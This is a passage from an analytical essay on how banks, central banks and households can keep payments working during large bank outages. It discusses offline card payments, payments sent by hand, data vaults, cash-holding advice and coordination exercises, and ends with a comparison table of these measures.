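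The Riksbank's *Offline payments* explains how a card payment works without a connection. The customer inserts the card and enters a PIN. The card's chip approves the purchase itself, up to a certain amount, and the terminal stores the transaction. When the connection returns, the terminal sends its stored transactions to the shop's payment company, which pays the shop and collects the money from the customer's bank. Nobody checks the balance until then, so somebody has to absorb the loss if the account is empty.

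The scheme covers most Visa and Mastercard cards that seven banks have issued to people aged 18 or over. It works only with a physical card, so customers who pay by phone need to carry one and remember its PIN. The Riksbank has also begun studying whether Swish, Sweden's mobile payment service, could work offline. No long outage has tested the scheme yet.

Neither system helps a shop whose terminal has no power. Faella and Zamora-Pérez cite estimates that card spending in the affected parts of Spain fell by 41% to 42% on the day of the April 2025 blackout.

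Banks can still make large payments to each other by hand. During the attack that Kotidis and Schreft studied, banks phoned payments in, usually no more than three to a call. At that rate, a bank that normally sends 3,000 payments a day would need 1,000 calls. If each call took five minutes, ten people would be on the phone for more than eight hours. So before an outage, a bank needs a list of which payments to send first. Payrolls and money owed to other banks for that day's settlement are the obvious ones to put at the top. If dozens of banks phoned at once, the central bank's phone lines would limit how many payments got through.

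### A copy that nobody can change

All these methods assume that the bank still knows how much each customer has. Sheltered Harbor, an American industry initiative, covers cases where it doesn't. According to the American Bankers Association's *Sheltered Harbor*, participating banks copy critical account data every night into a vault in a standard format. The vault is encrypted, its contents can't be altered, and it is completely separate from the bank's own computers and ordinary backups. Each bank also names a restoration platform in advance. If all other ways of restoring the bank's systems fail, that platform can load the vault data and give customers access to their money while the bank rebuilds.

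This is a last resort for a failure rarer and more frightening than Chase's or TSB's, in which an attacker or a faulty program has destroyed or scrambled the accounts. It wouldn't have helped in an outage like Chase's, which lasted hours, or fixed TSB's troubles, since TSB's data arrived safely and the software around it failed.

A nightly copy is also slightly out of date. If the accounts are lost at 2 p.m. on Tuesday, the vault holds Monday night's balances, and the bank has to reconstruct Tuesday's payments from the records of card networks and payment systems. If the fault had been changing balances unnoticed for a month, the recent copies would contain the errors too, and the bank would need an older one. Still, even Monday's balance would probably calm customers more than any statement. The vault could also help deposit insurers that need a failed bank's data to pay customers quickly.

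Some banks hire a supplier to run the vault. FIS's *Protect customer data against cyberattacks and natural disasters* describes one such service, which extracts a bank's deposit data at the end of each business day, then checks, compresses and encrypts it. FIS calls itself the first service provider with Sheltered Harbor certification for data protection. If many banks use the same supplier, they share a new weakness, which is more dangerous if the supplier also runs their everyday software.

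If a data vault is unavailable one day in a hundred and its faults are unrelated to the bank's, it will be available 99 times out of 100 when the bank needs it. If one fault can take down both, the figure could be far lower, and nobody would find out until the bank needed the vault. Banks can reduce this risk by keeping the vault with a different company from the one that runs their accounts. Sharing a vault supplier with other banks can help a small bank, which is unlikely to build as good a vault by itself. If the shared supplier fails when no bank needs to restore anything, there is no immediate harm. A greater worry is that one restoration platform might have to serve fifty banks at once, which the supplier can test for in advance.

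UK regulators require banks to identify their important services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption the service can suffer before the harm becomes intolerable. Since the end of March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible circumstances. The rule can show a bank where it needs a backstop, though it doesn't provide one. If a bank's limit for payments is one day and rebuilding its systems takes three, it needs another way to make payments on the second and third days. The limits are probably least realistic when many banks are down at once, because customers can bear a day without one bank much more easily if they have another that works.

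### Cash in the kitchen drawer

Banknotes work without these systems once people have them. Faella and Zamora-Pérez studied how demand for euro cash changed in four crises: the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Iberian blackout and the Greek debt crisis. They compared actual demand with a forecast of demand without the crisis, based on earlier patterns and, where possible, on places the crisis hadn't affected.

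| Crisis | Where | Extra cash | Period | Rough amount per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Finland | €211 million | First month | €12 |
| Pandemic, 2020 | Euro area | €19.5 billion | 90 days | €57 |
| Debt crisis, 2014–15 | Greece | €11.2 billion | About six months | €1,000 |

Greeks withdrew something like 80 times as much per person as people in the countries near Ukraine, though the comparison is crude because the amounts are totals divided by population and the periods differ. People who feared a disruption wanted enough cash for a few days' shopping, whereas Greeks moved their savings because they doubted their banks and perhaps their currency.

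The blackout looked like the milder kind. Withdrawals on the Spanish mainland collapsed while cash machines had no power, then ran about 41% above forecast in the following days, even after allowing for the withdrawals people had missed. Some of this was people refilling their wallets. But withdrawals also surged on the day of the blackout in the Balearic and Canary Islands and in Ceuta and Melilla, where the power stayed on and the banks were working. Some of those customers may have been about to travel to the mainland, but others probably thought they might lose power next. Central banks saw no significant spike in their own deliveries of notes, so the total extra demand for cash was small.

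The Netherlands, Austria and Finland advise people to keep €70 to €100 in cash at home for each member of a household, or enough for about 72 hours. The Riksbank's *New recommendations for public payment preparedness* (2026) suggests 1,000 kronor (roughly $100) for each adult to cover a week's essentials. The Riksbank also recommends having cards from two different networks and access to Swish, which runs on different infrastructure from cards. Having several ways to pay protects people without taking much money out of their banks.

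Similar advice reached Americans after the outages. *Amid recent banking outages, should you start carrying cash again?*, a CNBC story that Inland News Today (2026) republished four days after Chase's trouble, quoted one financial adviser saying, "This is about preparedness, not panic." Another, who normally tells clients to keep enough cash for three days' spending, now thought they should hold more. The story also cited a Pew survey in which 42% of US adults used no cash in a typical week, up from 24% in 2015. They would be worst placed if cards stopped working.

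Advice to hold cash could itself empty the cash machines if everyone followed it at once. If each of America's roughly 130 million households took out $300, the total would be $39 billion, or about 0.2% of the $19.8 trillion in US commercial banks. Banks could supply that over a few months but not in one afternoon, and an empty cash machine, like many of Swedbank's in Latvia in 2011, makes it look as if the bank has run out of money.

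The timing of the advice therefore probably matters more than its content. The Riksbank published its recommendation in March, months before the November outages, and named a modest sum and its purpose. Swedes who followed it have one less reason to queue next time. People are more likely to go to cash machines at the same time if, days after an outage, they are told to hold "more" cash and also hear warnings of several more months of disruption, like those Stanek (2026) relayed in *How you can prepare in case of another bank outage*. The press can also make advice sound more alarming than it was. The Connexion's *European Central Bank recommends keeping €70* attributed to the ECB a recommendation that national authorities had made and that Faella and Zamora-Pérez had only described.

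None of this measures how the advice affects withdrawals. The Riksbank could find out fairly cheaply by comparing weekly cash withdrawals in Sweden before and after March 4 with those in Norway or Denmark.

### Practicing together

Most of these measures need several organizations to act at once, which they can rehearse. The G7 Cyber Expert Group, which coordinates financial cybersecurity policy among seven large economies, completed a joint exercise on May 18, 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026). Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities took part in the exercise, which simulated a large-scale cyberattack on all seven countries. It tested improvements to incident response, recovery and crisis communication that were based on earlier exercises. The group has also adopted a long-term plan to hold exercises more often.

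Its previous exercise of this kind, in 2024, included 23 financial authorities as well as private companies, according to the Banque de France. The Treasury's announcement of the 2026 exercise mentions only authorities. If private companies were left out, that would be a real limitation, since they run most of the systems that would have to recover. The Treasury called the exercise a success but published no results, so outsiders can't tell what went wrong or how long decisions took.

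Both scenarios were attacks, but officials say the November 2026 outages weren't. In a useful next exercise, faulty patches would take several banks offline, with no attacker involved, and a false report would claim that one of them is out of cash. Participants would have to decide who speaks about what, whether to lend to a bank whose figures are a week old, and which payments to send by hand. The participants should include the suppliers that several banks share.

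The table matches each measure to four kinds of trouble.

| Measure | Outage at one bank | Outage at many banks | False rumour | Real losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit insurance | Pays nothing, but reassures insured customers | Same | Takes away most households' reason to run | Pays up to the limit, usually within days |
| Central bank lending | Covers withdrawals when service returns; helps banks waiting for payments | Useful if the central bank's payment system works | Lets a sound bank pay everyone who asks | Buys time, but can shift losses to depositors who stay or to the insurer |
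| Suspending withdrawals | The outage has already done it | Can work if all banks close together and have a reopening date | Likely to confirm the rumour | Stops early leavers from taking more than their share |
| Stand-in card processing | Keeps cards working | Works while the card networks do | Little use | Little use |
| Offline card payments | Seldom needed | Covers essential shopping for days | Little use | Little use |
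| Payments by hand | Sends the most urgent ones | Overloaded quickly | No use | No use |
| Account-record vault | Restores balances if everything else fails | Slower if banks share a supplier | Helps only if the rumour is about lost records | Gives the insurer data to pay from |
| Impact tolerances and exercises | Expose gaps in a bank's recovery plan | Exercises help authorities coordinate | Exercises can rehearse a shared answer | Little use |
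| Cash already at home | Covers groceries | Covers groceries when cards fail too | Gives people one less reason to queue | Covers the wait for an insurance payout |
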